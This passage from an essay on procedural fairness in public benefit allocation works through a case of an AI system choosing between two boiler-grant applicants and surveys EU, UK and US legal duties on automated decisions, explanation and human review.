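- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting people's needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation revises it if new evidence or arguments justify a change.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other conditions.

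A list of diagnosis codes could meet all four conditions if the agency published the list and its reason for leaving out each disputed illness, let patients argue for adding one, and answered to a court or regulator. South Africa's grant system did not meet the appeals condition because applicants could not submit new evidence, and Arkansas did not meet the publicity condition because officials could not explain their own formula.

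The main objection is that the conditions do not determine which principle an agency should use. One agency could rank applicants by need and another by years of contributions, and both could publish their reasons, hear appeals and accept oversight by a regulator. Daniels and Sabin can reply that their proposal is meant for people who disagree about principles but can still agree on a procedure.

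That reply works only if people can agree on which reasons are relevant. The relevance condition excludes some reasons, such as an applicant's friendship with the mayor. But Daniels and Sabin wrote it for health care, so it assumes that the aim is to meet needs. In a contributory pension scheme, fair-minded people would also consider past payments relevant. Someone has to decide what a programme is for before anyone can apply the relevance condition. If the legislature has left that open too, a jury or a vote could help to decide it. Publicity and appeal would then let other people see the choice and object to it.

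### One grant and two broken boilers

Suppose a city's winter fund has £400 left on a Friday afternoon, and more money will arrive in two weeks. Two applicants have broken boilers that would each cost £400 to repair. Eva is 61, has worked for forty years, and has an electric heater that keeps one room warm. Karim is 24, has worked for six months, and has no heating. The rules require only that applicants be in hardship, and both are. Karim ranks first by need and Eva by contributions. The AI system that processes the city's applications could respond in several ways.

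The system could follow the nearest official purpose. If the council created the fund to prevent illness caused by cold, the money should go to Karim, and the system can approve him immediately. This approach would also treat similar pairs of applicants alike. But official documents often state several purposes. If the council also promised to support "residents who have served the city", the system would have to choose between the two purposes without authorisation.

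The system could refer the case to a person. A named official would then be accountable for the decision and could phone Eva to ask whether her heater is safe. However, another official might decide differently, and if nobody looks at the case until Monday, Karim will spend three nights in the cold.

If the system showed the result under each principle, the official would see that Karim comes first on need and Eva on contributions, and an auditor could later check which principle she had followed. This would help her decide, but she would still have to choose between the principles. The designers also influence her choice by deciding what to show. If they show need and contributions but not the applicants' ages or health, she may forget to ask about them.

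Splitting the difference would give each applicant £200, and neither would get a working boiler. It would make more sense if they needed fuel vouchers, since half the fuel is still useful. Even then, equal shares would treat the two principles as equally important, which is itself a view about justice that someone should have to defend.

Finally, the system could draw lots. A draw is quick, but it would ignore Karim's greater need, since he is colder than Eva. The city would also have to record the draw so that staff couldn't repeat it until they got the name they wanted.

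| Response | Equal treatment | Delay | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the official purpose | Good if one purpose is clear | None | Good if the city has published its interpretation |
| Refer to a person | Depends on the official | Hours or days | Good if the official has time and gives reasons |
| Show each result | Depends on who then decides | Little in itself | Good, because the choice is visible |
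| Split the money | Equal sums, but unequal needs | None | Poor unless the city has defended the split |
| Draw lots | Equal chances, but unequal needs | None | Good only if others can check the draw |

If the purpose is clear, the system should follow it and record that it did. If it isn't, the best response is to send the case to an official the same afternoon, with the result under each principle, and to lend Karim a heater while he waits. Drawing lots is suitable when the official cannot find a relevant difference between the applicants. Splitting the benefit is suitable when half of it helps about half as much as the whole.

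The city should also keep a list of such cases. If forty of them come up in one winter, it can put the question to the council, or to a jury that includes past applicants, and publish a rule before the next winter.

### Legal duties to explain and review

Existing law limits some of these choices. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A member state can authorise such decisions by law, but only with suitable safeguards, such as a right to human review.

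Adding an official who approves everything may not avoid these rules. In a December 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning would plausibly apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always accept a ranking.

The EU's AI Act will add more specific duties for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, and systems that triage emergency patients. A tool that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, can be exempt. Agencies will have to assign trained people who can override the system, and tell claimants that the system is being used. A person whom a decision seriously affects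 will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, claimants in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and on national law about official decisions.

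Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does. But an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the United States, *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires an agency to give a welfare recipient notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops her payments. An impartial decision-maker must also state the grounds for the decision and the evidence behind it. These duties apply whether or not the agency uses AI.

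None of these laws specifies whether need or contributions should decide a close case, but a good explanation would show which one did. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The company may be able to meet this requirement by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. If Eva lived in the EU and a computer had refused her the grant, the city could tell her that ten more years of work would have made no difference, but that having no heater would have. She would then know that the city had ranked applicants by need, and she could argue against that choice.
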